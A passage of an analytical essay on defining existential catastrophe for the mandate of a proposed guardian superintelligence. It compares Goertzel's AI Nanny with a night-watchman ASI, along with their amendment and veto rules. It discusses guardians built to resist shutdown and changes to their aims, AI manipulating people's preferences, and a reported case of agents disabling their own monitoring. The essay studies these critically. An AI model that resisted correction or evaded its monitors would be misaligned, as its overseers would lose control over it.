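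A weaker form of Dichotomy may also be enough, in which most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave a future worth less than a tenth of what it could have been. Those lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes themselves, and cases like the 5 per cent loss would be rare. Nobody knows whether this weaker form is true, and it assumes a world without a guardian AI. The AI could use permanent bans and inspections, so it might cause many of the moderate, lasting losses that would otherwise be rare.

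Another reply is that groups may divide the stars, but there would be so many groups that the good and bad ones would average out. The total value would then be hard to change except by making sure that humanity survived until the groups separated. This works if the groups develop independently, but a world government formed before they left could impose the same restrictions on all of them.

The most persuasive reply for a guardian AI is that rivals might more easily agree on a mandate limited to preventing disasters. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, because the promise does not commit them to any particular future. They would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent. They would have to settle that question before telling an AI to improve the future, but not before giving it a list of disasters to prevent.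 A mandate that rivals can accept may be worth having even if it misses some improvements.

A commenter on Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, makes the more practical complaint that the rule assumes people know how to reduce existential risk. Some would slow AI development, while others would continue it, hoping to solve the safety problems before less careful people build it. A superintelligence would probably know better which to choose, but people would have to decide whether to build one before they could ask it.

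### A mandate already written into law

The United States has written definitions of this kind into law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires officials to assess the largest dangers and plan for them, but it gives nobody the power to stop one. The Act's definitions appear in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, where existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and global catastrophic risk is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

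The first definition is factual and matches the extinction reading, except that it does not mention successors. The second is wider than the collapse reading because the harm need not be permanent. It also depends on values, since an anarcho-primitivist might deny that losing industry would set civilisation back. Congress used two terms, so it did not have to decide whether a terrible war that people survive is "existential".

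The Act also gives "global catastrophic and existential threats" a single definition. Its examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. A U.S. Senate bill mentioned human extinction in this definition. The enacted text omits extinction but includes threats that could destroy critical infrastructure, which elsewhere in U.S. law means systems vital to the United States. Read literally, the definition could cover an attack on the American power grid that affected no other country.

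The list of examples largely determined what officials studied. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which RAND produced for the Department of Homeland Security, looks 30 years ahead. It covers the hazards on the list and narrows "emerging technologies" to AI and synthetic biology, treating the latter as a possible cause of pandemics. It has no separate chapters on world dictatorship, suffering digital minds or value erosion. It does say that AI could destabilise governments and disempower humanity, so it includes part of the potential reading under a heading about technology.

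Willis and colleagues also bring human potential back into the definition. After quoting the Act, they write that existential risk involves "a type of permanent, unrecoverable end of human potential", which is much closer to Ord's wording than to the Act's. People often confuse this broader meaning with extinction. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists keep reporting Ord's 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

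A factual definition did not produce agreement about the facts either. Willis and colleagues accept that ecological damage from a nuclear war could cause extinction, while the later RAND team led by Vermeer expected some people to survive. Willis and colleagues also report estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80 per cent. They found little empirical evidence on the likelihood or consequences of an AI catastrophe.

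A guardian AI's mandate could copy the Act's list. People could read it, see that it did not cover their religion or constitution, and object to particular items. But a fixed list would miss new dangers, and a phrase such as "emerging technologies" could let the AI regulate most of engineering. The Act requires a new report every ten years, and Congress can amend the law at any time. A list would suit a guardian AI only if people could amend it too.

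### Whether the wide definition builds in one vision of the future

Cremer and Kemp's complaint about utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions applies most clearly to Bostrom's 2013 scheme, in which humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity. They point out that this scheme would count both an early nuclear extinction and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress as existential catastrophes. They expect most people to find that comparison strange. They cite a survey as evidence that the underlying values are unusual: only 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

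Ord's definition avoids deciding what a good future is by leaving "potential" unspecified. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then spend a long time deciding together what to do with its future, which he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot protect their potential before they know what it is. They argue that keeping every option open doesn't solve the problem, because nobody wants to keep the dystopian ones, and deciding which futures are dystopian is already a moral choice. They also prefer Bostrom's openness about his values to neutral wording that hides the values behind a definition.

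Cremer and Kemp somewhat exaggerate the difficulty of drawing the line without deciding what a good future is. Someone can keep a child out of danger without knowing what career the child will choose. Cremer and Kemp concede that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good futures at once. Their objection has more force where safety measures favour one future over another. They mention the surveillance Bostrom considers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which some people would welcome and others would find appalling. A guardian AI could not postpone the choice about surveillance until after the Long Reflection, because it would have to start watching people at once.

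Greaves's account allows much of the separation that Cremer and Kemp want between studying extinction and judging futures. She suggests keeping the concept of existential catastrophe evaluative and using it to choose particular events, such as an AI-enabled lock-in, which scientists can then study in less loaded terms. But the separation works better for research than for a mandate, because other researchers can study tyranny if some study only extinction. An AI that prevents only extinction leaves people to live under tyranny, so the people who set that limit have made a moral choice, whether or not they describe it as one.

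Cremer and Kemp also suggest that people could begin by naming dystopias that most theories of value would reject, instead of looking for a shared idea of humanity's potential. This approach would suit a guardian AI well. They want a much wider range of people to take part in such decisions, and the case for that is stronger when a machine will enforce the result. The list of dystopias might include hereditary slavery, mass torture and a world dictatorship that nobody can remove. It would probably not include the end of technological progress, which Bostrom and Ord would count as a catastrophe and many other people would not. An AI that enforced only the agreed list would let humanity permanently stop inventing things, as long as nobody had forced it to.

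## What proposed guardian AIs would do, and whether they would be catastrophes themselves

Two published proposals describe a guardian AI in enough detail to compare its duties with the three readings. Both would have the AI do more than prevent an agreed list of dystopias, and both include duties that mainly keep it in charge.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed a guardian AI that would hold power for a limited time, like a nanny who looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots, along with factories, self-driving cars and the systems that run buildings. While it kept dangerous technology in check, people would work out how to create a far more powerful AI safely.

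Goertzel's case rests on four factual claims and a value judgement. He thinks that people cannot stop technology from advancing, and that each advance lets smaller and less skilled groups do more damage. He also thinks people are becoming less able to watch for such dangers themselves. He expects a limited guardian to be easier to build than a vastly more intelligent AI that would reliably stay friendly. His value judgement is that a permanent or very long brake on new technology would be bad, which is why he wants the guardian to give up its power.

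The AI would have three main duties:

- to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of such things as food, water, housing and computers
- to block any new technology that could stop it from achieving its other goals
- to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

Goertzel also wanted it to have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, quickly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to stay open to suggestions that it was misinterpreting its goals.

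He was plainly worried about extinction, but he did not mention it in any of the AI's goals in this sketch, which he called highly simplified. The AI would stop a deadly plague because one of its goals was to help end involuntary death.

### The night watchman

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 forum post by an AI alignment researcher, proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would keep the peace between countries. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, preserves its own monopoly on force, and does little else.

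The proposal is meant for a world where the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, war is possible, and researchers have largely learned how to make AI systems trustworthy. The major powers would first agree on the guardian's duties, then build it openly enough for each to check that nobody had given it a hidden loyalty.

If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would tell Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, the AI would destroy Russia's weapons without hurting anyone. It would also stop genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, but would leave ordinary murders to national police forces. The author accepts that the major powers might demand exceptions, and that China might join only if the AI would not defend Taiwan.

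The night watchman's other duties concern what countries do once they are at peace. It would stop any country from claiming large parts of space too early. The post's example is an imagined treaty of 1700 in which England gave up its parts of Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody today would feel bound by it, because the signatories did not speak for later generations and did not understand what they were trading. The night watchman would also forbid extortion in negotiations and prevent dictatorships that AI could make permanent.

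### Which reading each duty needs

The table gives the narrowest reading of "existential catastrophe" that requires each duty. Several duties are broader than any reading justifies, so their entries cover only part of them.

| Guardian | Duty | Narrowest reading that requires it | Does it keep the guardian in power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity | None | No |
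| AI Nanny | Block technologies that threaten its goals | Extinction, if they could kill everyone; otherwise often none | Yes |
| AI Nanny | Hand over control within 200 years | Potential | No |
| Night watchman | Stop large-scale bioterrorism | Extinction, if the pathogen could kill everyone | No |
| Night watchman | Block or inspect rival superintelligences | Extinction | Yes |
| Night watchman | Stop invasions | Collapse, if the war could bring down civilisation | No |
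| Night watchman | Stop genocides | None | No |
| Night watchman | Prevent permanent dictatorships | Potential | No |
| Night watchman | Void early claims to space | Potential | No |
| Night watchman | Forbid extortion | None | No |
| Night watchman | Resist shutdown and changes to its aims | None | Yes |
| Night watchman | Improve itself and acquire resources | None | Yes |

Ending scarcity would probably change daily life more than any other duty in the table. Humanity has always lived with disease, death and shortages, so none of them is an existential catastrophe on the usual view. But on the view that a desirable future is one that as many people alive today as possible live to see, the potential reading would cover ending involuntary death. Even then, an AI that ran the farms, hospitals and building sites would be more like a government than a guard.

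No reading of "existential catastrophe" requires a guardian AI to stop genocide, because humanity can survive a genocide and recover, but few people would want to drop that duty. A separate clause on mass death would cover some cases. But a threshold of 10 million deaths would let a regime exterminate a people of 2 million, so the mandate would have to name genocide explicitly.

The ban on extortion is difficult to justify and even more difficult to apply. In the post's example, the United States threatens to publish pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. The threat would be nasty, but it wouldn't endanger anyone's long-term future. Defining existential catastrophe as a loss of potential would cover extortion only if the extorter gained something permanent and enormous, such as most of the reachable stars.

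The duties that keep the guardian in power are justified indirectly, since an AI that any government could switch off could not reliably stop a plague. But each duty that people add to the mandate gives the guardian more to defend. A guardian that only prevented extinction would need to protect its ability to watch laboratories and rival AIs. The AI Nanny also has to end scarcity, so it might block a harmless technology because it used up materials needed for housing.

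The night watchman would also improve itself to raise the level of AI that it considered safe for others to have. Countries will want more powerful AI systems, and the guardian can allow them only while it stays ahead. The AI Nanny would instead hold its own intelligence roughly steady, so it would also have to hold back everyone else's.

### Too many duties or too few

Readers criticised the night-watchman proposal from opposite directions. One thought no major country would accept it because it contained "poison-pill" duties. This commenter argued that no great power would give up invasion as a last resort, and that nearly all negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense because they use leverage over the other side. The commenter also thought the duty to void early claims to space was unnecessary, because countries ignore absurd claims anyway. Spain and Portugal often renegotiated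 the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the newly discovered world between them, and almost everyone else disregarded it.

The commenter concluded that if extinction is a real danger, people should not also ask the AI to settle international conflicts, and that if it isn't, they should give the AI much more ambitious goals than keeping the peace.

Another commenter thought the night watchman would miss two possible catastrophes: people gradually losing influence to AI systems without any war, and a superintelligence under one country's control using propaganda to disrupt another country's culture. The night watchman could try to stop the propaganda, but it would have to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence, and a slightly wrong rule might lock in something bad. The commenter added that enforced peace might make gradual disempowerment easier to solve, since states would be under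 less pressure to compete economically.

Both criticisms can be right, because they judge the proposal by different standards. The first critic is concerned with what rival governments would sign, and the extinction reading does best by that standard. The potential reading reflects the second critic's concern, which is what could ruin the future. Adding duties to satisfy the second critic would make rival governments less likely to sign.

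The post's author is more hopeful about agreement and points to the US Constitution. The American states disagreed about the slave trade and how many representatives each should have, but they compromised because they all wanted a union. However, part of that compromise protected the slave trade for twenty years at the expense of people who had no vote, which makes the comparison less encouraging. An exception for Taiwan would likewise have other governments bargain away the safety of people who might have no say.

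A third commenter had independently thought of a "Guardian AI" limited to stopping other self-improving AIs and self-replicating weapons, such as engineered viruses. This scope is close to the extinction reading, and the commenter warned that general peacekeeping would make the idea much more difficult. The guardian could start with this narrow mandate and take on further duties only as more countries agreed to them. But if it resists changes to its aims, people would need a way to amend the mandate built in from the start.

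### The guardian judged by its own mandate

Under the extinction reading, nothing the guardian AI does to living people counts as a catastrophe as long as humanity continues. Suppose it moved everyone into comfortable, closely guarded settlements where nobody could build a weapon. This would reduce the risk of extinction, which is the AI's job. The instruction to "otherwise leave people alone" would not clearly forbid it, because the settlements could be considered part of preventing extinction. Only limits on the AI's methods, such as a requirement of proportionality or a ban on imprisoning innocent people, would rule the settlements out.

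A guardian with only this mandate would also have no reason ever to stop operating, because some risk of extinction will always remain, if only from nature.

Under the collapse reading, a guardian would count as a failure in somewhat more cases. It would fail if it stopped the survivors of a collapse from rebuilding, for example by forbidding the technologies that had destroyed their ancestors. It would also fail if it permanently halted progress, but only if the society had collapsed before and recovery meant a return to continued growth.

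A guardian could make civilisation more fragile. If robots under the AI Nanny's control grew the food and built the houses, people might forget how to do these things, and a fault in the AI could cause the collapse it was meant to prevent. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes how growing reliance on AI systems could make them harder to replace, even if they stopped being obedient. Under the collapse reading, a guardian would have good reason to let people keep running farms and factories.

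The guardian's own rule could count as an existential catastrophe only under the potential reading. If a mandate requires the AI to stop any regime that its people cannot remove, and people cannot remove the AI, then the AI is such a regime. It would therefore have to judge whether it had become too dangerous. It would also be more dangerous than a guardian under the other readings, because it would need more power to supervise governments, property in space and perhaps the whole economy.

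The night-watchman post considers whether creating the guardian would be a lock-in. Its author expects to avoid this because the AI would mostly keep the peace, and would leave people to divide up the universe later, when they are wiser and more secure. Some commenters disagreed. One called the plan a form of mass disempowerment and doubted that an AI in charge of the world could interfere as little as its supporters hope. Another thought a global monopoly on violence was alarmingly close to global authoritarianism.

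Keeping the peace would greatly affect who gets what. One commenter pointed out that war is the last resort behind today's negotiations, so banning it changes what each side can expect if talks fail. On Earth, the new default might be that everyone keeps what they already own. That would protect weak countries, but it would also protect every existing border and fortune, however unjust, and give the owners little reason to compromise. In space nobody owns anything yet, so the guardian's designers would have to decide what happens if nobody can agree, and the division of the universe might depend on their decision.

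Whether a guardian AI would itself be a catastrophe depends on how likely it is to become a tyrant. Suppose that without a guardian, humanity has a 20 per cent chance of extinction and otherwise a future worth 100, so the expected value is 80. A guardian would remove the extinction risk, but it might become a permanent tyrant and reduce the future's value to 0.

| Chance that the guardian becomes a permanent tyrant | Expected value with the guardian | Better than 80? | Is launching it an existential catastrophe, with α at 50%? |
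|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | Yes | No |
| 30% | 70 | No | No |
| 50% | 50 | No | No |
| 70% | 30 | No | Yes |

Between 20 and 60 per cent, launching the guardian would make the future worse on average but would not be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's formula. People deciding whether to build one should therefore compare expected values as well as ask whether the guardian would pass the test they plan to give it.

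### Handing over control after 200 years

Both proposals are intended to keep a guardian from ruling forever. Goertzel's handover is easier to reconcile with a guardian that defends its power, because giving up control is one of the guardian's goals. A more intelligent AI would normally threaten the AI Nanny, but the Nanny could not hand over control if it blocked every such AI.

However, the list requires the AI Nanny to give control to "a more intelligent AI" without specifying who chooses the successor or what it should value. The AI Nanny could comply by building a slightly cleverer copy of itself and handing control to the copy. Even a handover made in good faith would leave people under the control of a more capable AI, which might have no duty to give up that control.

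Goertzel expects people to spend the 200 years learning how to make the successor safe. If they fail, he suggests launching the AI Nanny again for another couple of centuries. That is sensible if people can still refuse. But if the chance of renewal at the end of each term were 90 per cent, perhaps because life without the AI Nanny had become frightening, the chance of ten renewals in a row would be 35 per cent. Ten renewals would keep it in power for 2,200 years in total.

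The fixed term could also be too long. Goertzel accepts that if people solved the problem after 20 years, they would have to wait the other 180, although "within 200 years" seems to allow an earlier handover. He thinks the wait would do no harm, since the AI would be keeping everyone alive and reasonably happy.

He acknowledges a worse possibility, that somebody might discover a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when people could no longer undo their mistake. His whole reply to this objection is "Oops." The AI's duty to listen to people would help only if it was misinterpreting its goals, not if it understood them perfectly and they were wrong.

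A guardian AI could also do harm by misinterpreting its instructions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two October incidents in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them.

Goertzel's inhibition against doing what a strong majority would oppose offers only weak protection. The AI would have to predict what people would think if they knew its plans, and it could satisfy the rule by changing their opinions. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly mention that an AI built to satisfy people's preferences might alter their brains so that they wanted whatever was easiest to provide. The inhibition also would not protect a minority that most people would be happy to see suppressed.

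### Amendment by the major powers

The night watchman would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed before its creation. The post suggests that a consensus of the world's major powers could amend its duties or retire it. In theory, this is compatible with its duty to resist shutdown, since that duty would not apply to those entitled to dismiss it.

This still falls short of what some governments now demand. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the British prime minister called in November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

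Consensus is hard to reach. If each of five powers independently had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to retire a faulty guardian, the chance of all five agreeing would be only about 33 per cent. With ten powers it would be 11 per cent. If seven votes out of ten were enough, the chance of retiring the guardian would be 88 per cent. Real governments influence one another, and an obvious fault might unite them, but any power that did well under the guardian would have a reason to veto its retirement. If consensus were required, a permanent dictator who was useful to nobody else could keep the guardian in place alone.

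A lower threshold is also dangerous, because a group of powers could remove the guardian to start a war. A delay might help more than a higher threshold. If seven of ten powers had to vote for retirement twice, ten years apart, they could correct a lasting fault but could not easily use the procedure for a surprise attack. Ten years would be far too long to wait if the guardian had begun to do serious harm, so the mandate might also let fewer than seven powers suspend its most drastic capabilities at once.

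Somebody would also have to decide which countries count as major powers. The post advises against naming the United States and China, because they might not matter much in a hundred years, just as a treaty that still gave the Vatican great power would seem odd today. But if the mandate describes major powers in general terms, the guardian may have to decide which countries fit the description, and so choose who could dismiss it. A human court could make that decision instead, provided the AI had to obey even rulings against it.

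The post suggests that the guardian could settle unclear cases by asking a panel of people or AIs, predicting what a simulated panel would agree on, or working out a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength. Simulating a panel in enough detail might create conscious minds, which a mandate that limited suffering would have to regulate. The bargain would favour the strong, and any rule that counts only major powers would leave most countries without a vote. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites an argument by Han that AI governance poses its most pressing problems when authority is binding and the process behind it is undemocratic. A guardian created by a few governments and binding on everyone would have both features.

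Even a good voting rule would be useless if people could no longer manage without the guardian. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that preventing gradual disempowerment requires attention to the "practical reversibility of delegation", as well as to who has the right to decide. If the powers disbanded their disease surveillance because the guardian did it better, they could still legally retire the guardian a century later, but doing so might leave them open to the next plague. To be able to retire it safely, people would have to maintain their own laboratories, inspectors and courts, and occasionally run the world's defences without its help.

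### Several guardians that check one another

The post suggests that if the United States and China could not trust a single AI, each might build its own. The Chinese guardian would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one would oversee everyone else. In another version, one AI would decide what to do, a second would check that the decision was within the mandate, and a third would carry it out.

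The duty to resist shutdown conflicts with having the two guardians check each other. Each is supposed to defend itself and block rival superintelligences, but the other guardian is a rival superintelligence that must be able to stop it. If China attacked Taiwan, the American guardian might try to stop the attack while the Chinese guardian tried to stop the intervention. The checks would work only if each AI accepted being overruled by the other, at least on some questions, so their designers would have to drop or weaken the duty to resist.

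They would also have to decide whether one guardian could act alone. Suppose that the guardians make mistakes independently, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to intervene in any crisis and a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding not to in a real emergency.

| Rule | Chance of a wrongful intervention | Chance of missing a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 0.01% | About 2% |
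| Either may act | About 2% | 0.01% |

Which rule is better depends on the action. Either guardian should probably be able to stop an engineered virus alone, because missing a plague that could kill everyone is worse than closing a laboratory by mistake. Both should have to agree before removing a government, because that is much harder to put right. This arrangement would suit a mandate with a short list of extinction threats and a more cautious approach to politics. It would help less if the two AIs were trained in similar ways on similar data, because they might make the same mistakes.

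One commenter proposed giving the guardians separate territories instead, so that people could move to a territory whose rules they liked. Some guardians would allow more AI development than others, and this variety would protect people from a single worldwide tyranny. People could also escape local oppression, as long as every guardian let them leave. But a virus or a hostile superintelligence could cross the borders, so everyone's risk of extinction would depend on the most careless guardian. The territories would still need a common rule for threats to the whole world.

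### The decentralised alternative

Peterson and colleagues reject the search for one trustworthy guardian. They compare it to the old question in political philosophy of who should rule, and think philosophers made progress when they asked instead whether there had to be a single ruler. They argue that if people can give the first superintelligence the right goals, they can also design it not to take over. Its designers could then spread the technology among many AI systems that serve different people and keep one another in check.

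Peterson and colleagues regard civilisation itself as a kind of superintelligence, made up of people, companies, states and machines. It has no overall goal, but people have spent thousands of years developing laws and customs that encourage voluntary exchange, so it tends to serve human interests, though imperfectly. They would strengthen this system rather than replace it. An AI that must optimise everyone's future needs an answer to moral questions that philosophers have never settled, whereas people can leave those questions open under a system of rival AIs, which only has to keep any one AI from dominating.

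Their model is constitutional government. The framers of the US Constitution mainly wanted to prevent tyranny, so they set parts of the government against one another, accepting that this would make it slower. Peterson and colleagues think the Constitution kept most of its integrity for 150 years. That is impressive for a human institution, but the first term of Goertzel's AI Nanny would be 50 years longer, and nobody in government during those 150 years was vastly more intelligent than everyone else.

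A decentralised guardian would still have a guardian's powers. To defend against weapons built from molecular machines, Peterson and colleagues propose a network of automated watchers that monitor one another as well as everyone else. The network, which they say would have an effective monopoly of force, would enforce rules against coercion and quickly disable any watcher that broke them. If the watchers acted together reliably, the network might even be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since a democratic world republic can be one too. The main difference from a centralised guardian is that a single corrupt watcher could not seize the whole system, because the others would stop it.

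Building the network safely may be the hardest part. Countries could probably simulate it long before they could build it, which would give them time to agree on a design. But the first country able to build it might attack before the others caught up, and fear of such an attack could lead a peaceful country to strike first. Peterson and colleagues "see no simple answer" to this problem. Launching a single guardian carries much the same danger, since other countries might go to war to prevent it.

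The network would also need computers that attackers could not break into. Peterson and colleagues point out that engineers have known most of the necessary methods since the 1960s and 1970s, but that companies rarely adopt secure software if it costs even about 3 per cent more. Having many watchers would be little protection if they ran on the same insecure software, because one flaw could disable or corrupt them all.

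An example from their paper suggests that a decentralised system could recover from the kind of mistake that Goertzel could not undo. Ethereum is a computing network run by many participants, who have to agree on its records. In 2016 attackers used a bug in an investment program on the network to take about $60 million worth of its currency. Participants then created a new version of Ethereum in which the theft had not happened. Peterson and colleagues call this a terrible precedent, because the network's founding principle was that nobody could override its code. The ability to override the code might still be worth having in a guardian, but a large enough majority could also use it to remove a safeguard that protected everyone else.

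Peterson and colleagues also want people to keep some bargaining power when AI does most of the work. They support the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for an Inheritance Day, when everyone alive would receive an equal share of all unclaimed resources in space. A trust would hold most of each share and release it gradually, so that inexperienced owners would not lose everything at once.

Dividing space equally among the people alive on Inheritance Day would help prevent gradual disempowerment without putting a guardian in charge of the economy, but it conflicts with the night watchman's duty to void early claims to space. Those people would not represent later generations, and they would understand little of what they were receiving. Equal shares would be much better than letting one country take everything, but the division would still be a permanent decision made early. A lease that expired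 after a few centuries might give people an income without settling who owns space.

Governments could also block some threats without a superintelligent guardian. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* describes the institute's draft treaty, whose main purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. States that signed it could not develop or deploy superintelligence or let anyone in their territory work towards it. They could use sanctions against others who tried and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military operations. The ban would also cover superintelligent guardians. People would keep the power to repeal the treaty, but they would have to deal with plagues, wars and dictatorships themselves.
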